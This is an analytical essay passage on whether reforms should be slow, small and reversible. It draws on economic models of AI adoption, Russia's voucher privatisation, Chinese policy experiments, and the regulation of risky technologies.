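Listokin's advice depends on how long a policy takes to evaluate, whether it can be reversed, and how often governments can change it. If the new policy in his example takes four years to evaluate, trying it is worth only about $495, and the government should keep what it has. If a new policy is irreversible and its results will become known anyway, he recommends waiting, as Arrow and Fisher would. In one such example, waiting is worth about $870 and immediate adoption $700. If governments can change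 any policy, but only every four years, he finds that they should often choose the one with the best average outcome, because the case for boldness and the case for delay are both weaker.

Listokin also distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm. An economy may recover from a terrible year, and the extinction of an obscure beetle is permanent without being a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe lowers a policy's average outcome, which may be reason enough to reject it, but in his view it doesn't remove the value of learning from a trial.

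Burke's defenders could answer that bold reforms are harder to reverse than modest ones. Listokin replies that some are and some aren't. That is true, but it means his advice depends on how hard each reform is to reverse, which reformers have to check each time. In the bolder version of the courthouse example, the closure was worth more only because reopening still cost 5. If a more ambitious scheme also dismissed the judges and raised the cost of reopening to 60, it would be worth 16, less than the modest scheme.

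### The case for adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the reasoning about waiting to technologies such as generative AI. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Each sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. They give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

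The model rests on three main assumptions. First, damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, because a better system does more harm in the wrong hands. Second, a sector that has adopted the technology has a fixed probability of getting stuck with it. Third, society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of one, so society can learn without adopting the technology, as with the neighbouring region's results.

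A sector should adopt the new technology when

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *S*

Here *G* is the extra output the sector would get now, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. The probability of getting stuck is *η*, and *S* is the total later loss to a stuck sector. As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and *G* grows, so one sector after another passes the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

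In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old and new technologies start at the same level, and that the old one grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. They put the probability of a disaster at 20 per cent and its average arrival time at 20 years. If it happened, half of the sectors that had adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back, and each would suffer yearly damage of one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, adoption should start very slowly, speed up once society is fairly sure that the technology is safe, and reach every sector after about 40 years.

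The paper's most surprising result is that full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little. By its formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones should wait longer. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

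These figures are sensitive to *η*. If one sector in twenty got stuck instead of one in two, then by the same formula full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 15 years rather than about 43. If no sector ever got stuck, every sector should switch as soon as the new technology was better. Slow adoption in this model is therefore a response to irreversibility, and by the same reasoning a society that made AI easier to withdraw could adopt it much faster.

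In the model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it first in sectors that ought to wait, since disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector without changing the order, while a rule that bars adoption in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date can change it.

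The model requires the new technology's growth rate to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 per cent in the illustration. It therefore cannot describe an AI boom that raised growth to 10 per cent a year.

### The case for adopting AI to learn about it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms whether or not it adopts the technology. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms are discovered only through use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

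Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 33 per cent. If society learns by doing and can withdraw AI after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 49 per cent. Between 33 and 49 per cent, society expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to learn whether AI is harmful.

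If adoption is irreversible, the best policy is often to adopt AI in only part of the economy at first. Planners who put the probability of harm at 30 per cent would adopt AI everywhere at once if using it taught them nothing, but should start with about 59 per cent of the economy if they can learn from its use. At a 35 per cent probability of harm, they would not adopt it at all without learning, but should start with about 46 per cent if they can learn.

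Gans compares first-period adoption in each case with what it would be if no learning were possible:

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

He also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If a country has invested in cyber-security and retraining, a mistake does less harm, so the country has less to gain from finding mistakes quickly.

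### What the disagreement turns on

Both models assume that a harmful AI would do more damage than good, and in both a planner seeks the best result for society. They give different advice mainly because they differ on whether waiting brings information. Slow adoption makes sense in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because information arrives without use and users may be unable to withdraw. If information came only from use, delay would bring none, as with the courthouses when no neighbour had tried video. A sector that could always withdraw could adopt now and stop when bad news came.

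Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) call their assumption about learning a natural benchmark that also keeps the model tractable, and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That seems right for some harms. A laboratory can test whether a model helps an amateur break into a computer network without releasing the model widely. Other harms depend on how people respond. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, the harm from misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment. A test may show that a chatbot writes a good school essay, but not whether pupils who have it for five years learn to write.

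So the answer differs from harm to harm, and neither model supports one speed for AI as a whole. Gans's model also makes wide adoption look more informative than it usually is. In the model, a society that has adopted AI in a tenth of the economy has only a one-in-ten chance of noticing the harm. But a trial with 30,000 patients reveals about as much about a medicine in a country of 100 million people as in a country of one million. For harms that show up in individual users, society therefore needs an adequate trial rather than rapid adoption everywhere. Wide adoption reveals more only when the harm itself depends on wide use, as when employers stop trusting any written application. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage, which is more cautious than the model's "accelerate".

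In the version of his paper published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) still concludes that the best speed depends on how regulators learn. In a separate working paper, he finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, do better than advance restrictions in many situations. Such rules depend on someone noticing the harm and being able to trace it to whoever caused it.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea to governments, which face a version of Collingridge's dilemma of control when they regulate AI. They conclude that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whatever they later decide to do with it, and they consider the case overwhelming for anybody who thinks transformative AI is possible. In the courthouse example, this amounts to raising *r* and lowering *c* before closing any courthouses. The example supports them to a point,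 since a high *r* and a low *c* were worth £14 million to the ministry. But the ministry got that value only because it would have reopened the courthouses if the news was bad, and a government too embarrassed to reverse a decision gains nothing from being able to reverse it.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations begin with a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) object that nobody can know the probabilities of most climate risks in the usual statistical sense, because there are no repeated trials to count. The same is true of a society's first encounter with advanced AI.

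Reversibility partly solves this problem. If the ministry can't reverse the courthouse closure, it needs to know whether the chance of failure is above or below 25 per cent, because it should wait if the chance is higher and close at once if it is lower. If the ministry is sure to notice a failure and can reopen the courthouse for £5 million, closing at once is better than waiting whatever the chance of failure, so it doesn't need the forecast that Croy said was essential.

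An outcome nobody has thought of is worse than one with an unknown probability. The ministry monitors the number of claims and the length of hearings, so it may miss problems it never thought to measure, such as someone off camera coaching witnesses. For such surprises, *r* may be close to zero, and reopening the buildings may not repair the damage.

The models also leave out rivals. Gans's model has a single planner, and the firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model don't race each other, because each has a sector to itself. Suppose two companies could sell the software for video hearings, and the first to launch will win the contract. If a company has the same payoffs as the ministry, an irreversible launch is worth 6 to it and waiting is worth 12. But if its rival launches first with probability *k*, leaving it with nothing, waiting is worth only 12(1 − *k*), so the company should launch if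 *k* is above one half. Both companies may then launch a product that each would have preferred to test for another year.

When trying something is costly and everyone can watch, rivalry may have the opposite effect, with each party waiting for another to go first. In Listokin's example of two jurisdictions, each gets $500 if neither tries a risky policy. If one jurisdiction tries it, it can expect about $495, while the other, which watches and copies a success, can expect about $550. The two together gain from the trial, but neither wants to run it. Listokin suggests that a central government could pay for such trials. Gans notes the same problem among countries, which benefit from one another's experience with AI and so are likely to provide too little of it.

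Finally, the calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Suppose that £36 million of the £40 million loss from failed video hearings would fall on people who give up their claims, and £4 million on the ministry. If the ministry looks only at its own budget, an irreversible closure is worth 10 + 12 − 1.6 = £20.4 million, far more than waiting. Even if it could reopen the courthouses for £5 million, it would not do so to save itself £4 million. The closure would be permanent despite being cheap to reverse and easy to monitor, because the only body able to reverse it would have no reason to.

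The claimants might change that if they could vote the minister out, but they are scattered, and many don't know that others have given up too. Gans does not model the possibility that AI concentrates economic and political power. That would make this problem worse, because the people who gain from a change could also prevent others from reversing it. Reformers who depend on votes face the opposite difficulty, because well-organised losers can block a reform that would benefit most people, as governments found when they dismantled communist economies.

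## Fast and gradual reform after communism, and experiments in China

After communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe in 1989, new governments had to turn planned economies into market economies while facing elections, and they had no theory of how to do it. The economists who advised them divided into two camps, shock therapy and gradualism. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, considers these names too narrow. The camps disagreed about speed, but also about how certain the gains were, how much of the old system to keep, and whether a government should be able to reverse a reform.

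Roland reports that by 2001 economists largely agreed on the advantages of stopping high inflation abruptly where politics allowed it. They disagreed much more about how to privatise factories, a step that is hard to reverse.

### Making reform hard to undo

Advocates of rapid reform expected voters to tolerate a lot of hardship for a short time after a revolution, and they wanted to act before that time ran out. They also distrusted partial reform because it creates groups that profit from stopping halfway. In Russia, traders who could buy oil at a low official price and sell it abroad at the world price had a strong incentive to keep the official price low. The reformers therefore wanted to introduce all the main changes at once and give enough powerful people a stake in them that no later government could return to planning. Most piecemeal reformers try to avoid this kind of entrenchment.

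Roland points out that two arguments made by advocates of fast reform conflict. They argued that the reforms work only in combination, and that a country reforming gradually could get stuck halfway. If the first argument is right, a half-reformed economy works badly and cannot last, so the country must soon continue the reforms or reverse them.

Russia's voucher privatisation was the boldest attempt. From October 1992 the government gave every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles to exchange for shares in state firms, sell, or put into an investment fund. Workers and managers could buy a majority of the shares in their own firm, and in most firms they did. By the middle of 1994 the government had privatised some 15,000 medium-sized and large firms. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, later said every factory sold was a nail in the coffin of communism.

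Suppose a welder sells his voucher for the price of a few bottles of vodka. A fund exchanges it for shares in a steel mill, and the mill's managers buy out the fund and sell the best machines abroad. Even if a court cancelled the managers' shares five years later, it could not bring back the machines, and nobody would know what to return to the welder.

No Russian government has since restored central planning, so in that respect the plan worked. But the plan also made its mistakes permanent. Managers stripped many firms of their assets, which the programme's advocates had not predicted. According to Roland, the people who gained most from privatisation became powerful enough to block later reforms, including tax reform, stronger law enforcement and more secure property rights. Vouchers were only partly to blame, because several of the largest fortunes came from a separate 1995 scheme in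 which the government gave banks shares in oil and metal companies as security for loans.

### Burke and Popper in Eastern Europe

Roland traces the gradualists' scepticism partly to Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek. Their influence is clearest in the work of the American economist Peter Murrell. In an essay in *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, Murrell uses Burke, Popper and Oakeshott to criticise the plans for Eastern Europe. A version of the essay appeared in 1992 as *Conservative Political Philosophy and the Strategy of Economic Transition*. He treats shock therapy as an example of Popper's utopian engineering, because its advocates chose their first steps based on the final destination and began by destroying what already existed.

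Murrell first argues that a leap to a new system is a bad bet, because far more rearrangements of a society would make it worse than better, and nobody can reliably tell which are which before trying them. He admits that this assumes existing institutions serve people's welfare at least a little. Many East Europeans thought theirs did not, and in that case even a blind bet may be worth taking.

His second argument concerns practical knowledge, which people acquire only by doing something. A parliament can copy another country's commercial code in a month, but not the habits of the judges and lawyers who make the code work. Murrell cites a finding that training a bank examiner takes five years in the United States. A government that privatises its banks in one year will therefore lack trained examiners for the next four, however good its laws are.

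He also describes governments destroying an institution before they had a replacement. Early in 1991 the communist countries abandoned their arrangements for bartering goods with one another, and their trade collapsed. Within months they were rebuilding parts of the old system. The Soviet Union and Hungary, for instance, agreed to swap $100 million worth of food and buses for raw materials. Murrell thinks it would have cost far less to keep the old arrangements going while new ones grew.

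Murrell contrasts privatising firms through a mass voucher scheme with selling them one at a time. Once a government has issued new property rights to millions of people, it cannot cancel them without wrecking the whole reform. A single sale is also irreversible, he says, but the government can change its policy before the next one.

Suppose a government owns 1,000 factories and sells them by a method that lets the buyers loot them, and it takes two years to discover the looting. If it sells 50 a year, it will have lost 100 factories by then and can sell the other 900 differently, whereas if it sells all 1,000 in those two years, it will have none left. Selling slowly helps in this example because the mistake reaches fewer factories. It doesn't make any of the sales easier to undo, although Murrell says that going slowly makes policies more reversible. The government could do equally well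 by selling 100 factories in a month and then waiting two years for the results.

Murrell favored slow change for the old state firms, but not for the whole economy. Lawyers, officials and credit were scarce, and he thought they would do more good helping new private firms than restructuring state ones. A government that left the state firms under some of their old controls might therefore reach a market economy sooner.

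Joseph Stiglitz, then the World Bank's chief economist, brought the criticism to a much wider audience in a 1999 speech. In *Whither Reform?*, Stiglitz (2000) argues that Russia's reforms failed because those responsible misunderstood both market economies and the process of reform. His adviser David Ellerman had argued against shock therapy and vouchers in an internal paper. In *Transitional Heresies of a Devil's Advocate*, Ellerman (2025) describes that paper as the basis of the speech.

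In an extract printed in Dollars & Sense's *World Bank Bigwig Blames Economists for Bad Advice*, Stiglitz observes that advocates of shock therapy blamed its failures on too little shock. They may have been right in some countries. But if every failure is treated as a reason for more shock, no result can count against the policy, and failures no longer lead to corrections. Roland similarly complains that one can almost always call a government's policies incomplete afterwards, even though politics limits what governments can complete.

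The two sides came closer on vouchers. In *Not poles apart*, Stiglitz and Ellerman (2001) thanked three Polish critics of the speech for agreeing with its case against voucher privatisation.

### Why voters may accept a reform they can cancel

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that chooses the speed and order of reforms when nobody knows how they will turn out. In the model, a gradual programme may be easier to start because people can turn back early if the first results are bad.

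A simplified example shows the logic. A government proposes two reforms that work only together. Freeing trade and farming is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the average voter, and closing loss-making factories will cost that voter 1. If the government does both at once and nobody can afford to undo the package, voters can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) − 1 = −1

so they refuse. Now suppose that it frees trade first and waits a year to see what happens. Living in a half-reformed economy for that year costs 1, and going back costs 2. If the news is good, the government closes the factories as well. If the news is bad, it goes back before the loss of 10 occurs. The programme is then worth

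0.5 × (10 − 1 − 1) + 0.5 × (−1 − 2) = 2.5

and voters agree to start.

If the news is good, voters also accept the factory closures, because refusing would mean giving up the gains from free trade. If the government closed the factories first, voters would learn nothing about trade during the year, and the programme would be worth −2. Roland therefore advises reformers to begin with the reform most likely to bring voters good news.

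In this example, the slow pace itself only makes voters worse off. They gain from the low cost of reversing the reform, and if reversal cost 7 instead of 2, the gradual programme would be worth nothing to them. If voters were 90 per cent sure that free trade would succeed, doing everything at once would be slightly better, worth 7 against 6.9 for the gradual programme. The advocates of shock therapy were about that confident. Roland thinks events proved them wrong, since hardly anybody had predicted the enormous fall in output after governments freed prices.

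Making a reform reversible can also weaken it. Investors will hesitate to open factories if the next government may bring back central planning. If so many hold off that success is worth 5 instead of 10, the gradual programme in the example is again worth nothing. This is a good argument for making good reforms hard to reverse.

Dewatripont and Roland found, however, that gradualism can attract more investment, because investors may have less to gain by waiting. The 1993 working-paper version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* adds that this investment may make the reform harder to reverse later. A gradual reform that is easy to cancel in its first year can therefore become almost impossible to cancel by its tenth.

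According to *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, gradualists and advocates of fast reform both wanted reforms to become irreversible. Advocates of fast reform hoped to constrain the next government by moving quickly, while gradualists hoped to win new supporters at each stage. They disagreed about whether reforms should become hard to reverse before the first results came in or only afterwards.

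### Why the country comparisons settle so little

Roland warns that his own initial summary of the evidence is too crude. In that summary, Central Europe's recovery appears to support shock therapy, while Russia's long decline and China's growth appear to support gradualism.

Countries are hard to classify as fast or gradual reformers because one country could make some reforms quickly and others slowly. Poland freed most prices and attacked inflation almost overnight in January 1990, and economists usually count it as the model of shock therapy. But it privatised its large firms slowly. Murrell cites a Polish official who reported in June 1991 that the government had privatised six companies by its preferred methods, while employees had bought out a hundred. Poland's later success could therefore support the case for either fast or gradual reform.

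The speed governments chose also depended on their circumstances. Reformers in Warsaw and Prague had much more public support than those in Moscow, which made it easier to reform quickly and to see the reforms through. The hope of joining the European Union gave Poles, Czechs and Hungarians a reason to endure the hardship of reform and to fear turning back. Roland thinks this prospect may explain why Central Europe escaped the collapse of government and the spread of crime that Russia suffered. Like Russia, the Czech Republic used vouchers and its firms lost assets to looting, but its economy and courts held up better.

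East Germany is also hard to interpret. It took over West Germany's laws and currency almost at once, and Murrell called the result the largest economic disaster in Europe since the war. But the two governments also converted East German wages into Deutsche Marks one to one, which left many firms unable to sell at a profit. A slower reform with the same exchange rate might have ruined them too.

The most serious dispute is about deaths. Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In a 2009 paper in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They classed a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for other reforms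 and differences between the countries, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in death rates, and suggested unemployment as one possible cause.

The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and found that the link between privatisation and higher mortality did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of privatisation, allowed a short delay before privatisation affected health, or let each country have its own underlying trend in mortality. They also compared regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatisation had raised mortality there in the early 1990s. Allowing for separate trends can hide a real effect that builds up gradually, but the regional comparison avoids the problem of comparing Russia with Poland.

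Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking saved many lives in the late 1980s, and Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller argued in 2013 that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the later deaths. The evidence therefore does not establish how many people rapid privatisation killed, or whether slower privatisation would have saved them.

### Fast change inside a boundary

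China is the gradualists' favourite example, but parts of its reform were very fast. In the late 1970s some villages divided their collective land among households, which delivered a quota to the state and kept or sold the rest. The leadership tolerated this, then promoted it, and by the end of 1983 almost every village farmed this way. Some 800 million people had changed how they made a living in about five years. As Murrell notes, the leaders had no grand plan and were spreading an experiment local officials had already tried. Higher farm incomes then built support for harder reforms of state industry.

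China freed many industrial prices without abolishing the plan first. A steel mill might have to deliver 80 tonnes at the official price but could sell anything above that at the market price. Buyers entitled to steel at the official price still got it, the mill earned more, and if the market had failed, the plan would still have been in place. Roland describes the system as designed to leave nobody worse off. It still harmed some people, because officials with access to cheap goods resold them at market prices, and public anger about this fed the protests of 1989.

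The special economic zones allowed fast reform within a limited area. In 1980 the government opened four of them on the south-east coast, where foreign companies could invest and trade under rules that applied nowhere else in China. The most famous, Shenzhen, was a rural county of about 300,000 people next to Hong Kong, and it now has more than 17 million. During the 1980s the government built a fence more than 80 kilometres long between the Shenzhen zone and the rest of the province, and Chinese citizens needed a permit to enter.

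China relied on containment in Shenzhen. Change inside the zone was fast and largely irreversible, and nobody could have turned the city back into rice fields. If the experiment had gone badly, the fence and the local rules would have protected the other provinces, but the people in the zone would have had to live with the result.

The zones were also poor experiments because they tried many policies at once, which made it hard to tell which policy caused which result. Their results also might not hold in an inland city, which doesn't have Hong Kong nearby. Elster had this kind of difference in mind when he warned about local trials. Despite these problems, the government opened 14 more coastal cities to foreign investment in 1984, only four years after the first zones.

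### From point to surface

China also tests individual policies in selected places before adopting them nationally. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described this in 2008 as "experimentation under hierarchy". A ministry picks a few "experimentation points", local governments work out the details, and the central government decides what to spread "from point to surface". Heilmann stresses that the method needs a central authority to protect local initiative, identify the general lessons and keep the provinces from diverging.

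Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted a little over two years and spread in more than two rounds. About 46 per cent never became national policy, although ministries had thought all of them promising enough to try. For example, a scheme to insure farmers against catastrophes never expanded beyond 14 provinces. Trials thus kept many policies from reaching the whole country, though Wang and Yang do not estimate how the country would have done without the trials.

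The trials were worse at showing what a policy would do elsewhere. In 80.7 per cent of the experiments, the chosen sites were richer on average than the places left out, even though the national planning commission had asked for representative sites. Wang and Yang found that the bias was slightly larger for simple policies than for complicated ones, so a need for capable officials to carry out complicated policies does not seem to explain it. They attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned that province about 29 per cent more experiments. Ambitious local leaders also took part in more experiments.

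Local governments chosen for a trial worked unusually hard to make it succeed. They spent about 5 per cent more in the relevant area, and other places did not match this when the policy went national. On average, the effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller after the national launch than during the trial. A policy that added one percentage point to growth in the trial sites could therefore be expected to add only about a quarter of a point elsewhere.

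Ministers do not seem to have made that correction. Wang and Yang looked at counties that received unexpected income from land sales during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. When a county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The version published four years later, *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025), also concludes that the central government is not fully sophisticated in interpreting its experiments.

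A biased choice of trial sites can make a reform look better than it is, as happened in one long trial in China. From 2003, provinces began to deal directly with some counties' finances, bypassing the prefectures. The first counties were comparatively rich, and they benefited. Poorer counties joined later, and their economies did worse. If the government had judged the reform after the first two years, it would have seen mostly the counties that gained. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have produced no net gain, because losses in some counties would have offset gains in others. The government never extended it nationwide.

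These trials also lacked the open criticism that Popper considered essential. Leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22 per cent higher chance of promotion, and failed experiments brought no comparable benefit, so the people who reported the results stood to gain from good ones. Places with recent unrest were much less likely to become trial sites, so ministries learned least about how a policy works where people are angry. Most failed experiments stopped spreading without an open cancellation, which gave officials elsewhere less chance to find out what had gone wrong.

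A government strong enough to confine a policy to a few counties can also impose it everywhere. In 1958, before these experiments, the Chinese Communist Party moved almost the entire peasantry into communes within months. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

Containment has weakened again more recently, with far less terrible results. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policies through 3.7 million documents and found that about 80 per cent of new policy ideas between 2004 and 2020 began with local governments. Before 2013, officials who innovated more had better prospects of promotion. This advantage then disappeared, and officials gained by complying quickly with orders from Beijing. The average central directive reached nearly three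 times as many prefectures as before, and local governments were twice as likely to copy it word for word.

Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from the centre suited local industries 18 to 22 per cent less well, and they estimated that this mismatch reduced output by 400 billion yuan. Under central orders, for example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms that could not cover their costs. Local rivalry also did harm, since cities whose leaders were competing for promotion were less likely to copy each other's good ideas, but the researchers estimated that the losses from centralisation were more than four times the gains.

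## Which of the conditions does the work

Reformers who ask for slow, small and reversible change may really need only reversibility. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. To correct an error, people have to undo it or repair the harm it did.
2. Speed matters only because a fast change can outrun correction or become entrenched sooner.
3. Scale matters only because a large change does more damage or costs more to undo.
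4. People can therefore correct a fast, large change that stays reversible, but not a slow, small one that doesn't.

The courthouse example partly supports this argument, because a ministry that could reopen its courthouses cheaply did better to close them at once than to wait. But this was true only if the ministry was sure to notice a failure, and the argument does not include that condition.

### When withdrawing a change is not enough

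In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved a pesticide called leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies. After the press publicised their illness, the agency quickly withdrew its approval, and the plant stopped production. An approval is one of the easiest decisions to revoke, but revoking this one could not cure the workers.

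Making a product easy to withdraw shortens only the last stage of a correction. Suppose 10,000 people use a product that permanently injures one user in 1,000 every month. It takes eight months to notice the injuries, two to trace them to the product, one to decide on a ban and one to clear the shops. By then the number of people injured is about

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 12 = 120

The number would fall to 110 if the shops could clear their shelves at once, and to 80 if doctors noticed the injuries after four months instead of eight.

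The conclusion is false if "reversible" means only that people can withdraw the change. A defender of the argument could reply that reversibility also includes restoring the people affected, so a change that injures people permanently was never reversible. Under that definition, the conclusion is close to a truism, and it is much less useful because nobody can be sure in advance which changes it covers. Engineers can usually find out before a launch whether they will be able to withdraw a product, but they cannot find out whether they will be able to repair all the harm it does unless they know what the harm will be.

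People can also correct an error without undoing the change that caused it, as long as they have another remedy that works. Soon after American farmers began to spray inorganic pesticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Orchard owners needed the bees to pollinate their trees, but they doubted the beekeepers at first. Entomologists therefore put netting around a tree with bees inside and sprayed it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s government advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before they sprayed. The orchard owners soon did so, and nobody had to give up the pesticide.

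### What speed and scale do to the evidence

The premise about speed leaves out rate-dependent tipping, where a change does damage only because it happens too quickly. Even if we count the pace as the error and slowing down as the correction, the system may tip before anybody sees a reason to slow down.

Speed also affects what people can learn. Suppose a hospital introduces ten new ward routines in the same month, each of which it can cancel in a day, and infections rise. If it cancels all ten, infections fall again, but the hospital loses the benefits of any good routines and still doesn't know which one to avoid.

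The hospital could instead search for the cause by cancelling five routines and waiting a month. If infections fall, the cause is among those five; otherwise it is among the others. By halving the list each time, the hospital can find a single harmful routine in at most four months, provided nothing else affects infections in the meantime. But if infections rise only when two of the routines are combined, the same search will lead the hospital to blame just one of them, depending on which routines it happened to cancel first. Cancelling that routine will bring infections down, but the hospital will wrongly believe that the routine is harmful by itself.

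Outside a hospital, other factors rarely stay the same for four months. In Morone and Woodhouse's example, a police force puts more officers on the underground railway and crime falls. The patrols may have caused the fall, or the economy or the weather may have. If crime had risen, the patrols might still have prevented some of it. So although the police can cancel the patrols whenever they like, they may not know whether they should.

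A change can be too large or too small to give good evidence about its effects. If it reaches everybody, there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and a very small trial may miss a rare harm. These problems are separate from how much damage the change does and how hard it is to undo, so the premise about scale is also too narrow.

### Power, will and consent

An error can last even when it would be easy to reverse. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* gives two reasons why regulators keep rules that don't work. People tend to overvalue things they made themselves, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, and regulators and the firms they regulate are reluctant to change a rule once they have spent money on it.

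The power to order a correction can discourage people from reporting problems. According to Morone and Woodhouse, many people in the American nuclear industry believed they would only hurt themselves by proposing safer designs for new reactors. They expected opponents of nuclear power to cite any such proposal as proof that the existing reactors were unsafe, and regulators to order expensive changes to all of them. A regulator that could require changes only in new reactors might have heard about more improvements, but it could not have made the old reactors safer.

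Reversing rules often makes it harder for people to plan, because they need to know which rules will apply. The Regulatory Review mentions an argument by the law professor Aaron Nielson that some rigidity in regulation is useful for this reason. A firm that expects every rule to last only a year may decide that complying properly isn't worth the investment, and the trial then shows only how firms respond to a rule they expect to disappear.

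People may also object to a trial that does them no lasting harm. Suppose a welfare office stops the payments of 500 claimants, chosen at random, to see whether they find work sooner. After a month it pays them everything it owes, with interest. Even those who managed to borrow the rent could fairly complain that the office had no right to experiment on them. The Regulatory Review notes that randomly assigning people or businesses to different rules raises questions about fairness and equal protection law.

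This objection holds whether or not anybody can correct the error. The welfare office may be able to reverse all the trial's financial effects and still be wrong to run it. Consent would answer much of the objection, but a trial limited to volunteers may provide little evidence about everybody else, as with Elster's worker-owned firms.

### Eight combinations

If reversibility alone decided whether people can correct an error, speed and scale would make no difference to the outcome once we knew whether a change was reversible. The cases in this table, in which scale means reach and "reversible" means that the change itself is fairly easy to withdraw, suggest otherwise:

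| Speed | Scale | Reversible? | Case | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Yes | Putting the clocks forward | A whole country can change overnight and later change back |
| Fast | Large | No | Russia's voucher privatisation | A mistake can reach thousands of firms before anybody learns from it |
| Fast | Small | Yes | Doubling one town's parking charge | An error that is easy to reverse can still last ten months |
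| Fast | Small | No | The Shenzhen economic zone | A boundary protects the people outside it but not those inside |
| Slow | Large | Yes | China's two-track industrial prices | Keeping the old plan running preserves a way back |
| Slow | Large | No | Carbon dioxide emissions | More time to react does not make the gas easier to remove |
| Slow | Small | Yes | Paving front gardens in one street | Each owner can undo one garden, but none can stop the flooding alone |
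| Slow | Small | No | Selling state factories one at a time | A government cannot take back a sale but can change how it makes the next |

Comparing the clocks with the vouchers supports the argument. Both changes were fast and national, but people could correct only the one they could reverse. The carbon dioxide case also fits.

Nobody can correct an individual factory sale, but the government can correct the programme by selling the remaining factories differently. The argument's conclusion is therefore wrong about the programme, since it implies that nobody can correct sales that are slow, small and irreversible. Similarly, the rest of China could have learned from a failure in Shenzhen. People can correct a policy made up of many separate decisions without reversing any of them, as long as enough of the decisions are still to come.

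The parking charge and the gardens suggest that reversibility is not enough. In the parking case, the council had every legal power it needed but acted too late to help the café. The street flooded even though the gardens had all three recommended properties.

These eight cases can refute a claim that a property is always necessary or always sufficient, because one counterexample is enough. We can't use them to estimate how often each property helps, because they were deliberately chosen and two are invented.

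### Trial and error with dangerous technology

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear power and industrial chemicals. Robert Goodin held that people should rely on trial and error only when they have good reason to expect small errors and can recognise errors quickly and correct them. He thought risky new technologies usually failed these tests. The same fault might cause a minor accident in one reactor and a disaster in another, and the harm from leaking waste might appear too late to revise the policy.

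The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky discussed Goodin's conditions in *Searching for Safety* (1988) and thought they ignored the danger of not trying. He had already made the main point in a letter dated 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that a society that permits only trials guaranteed against error will try nothing new, and wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. He argued that such a society will therefore have fewer mistakes to learn from and will leave more of its existing errors uncorrected.

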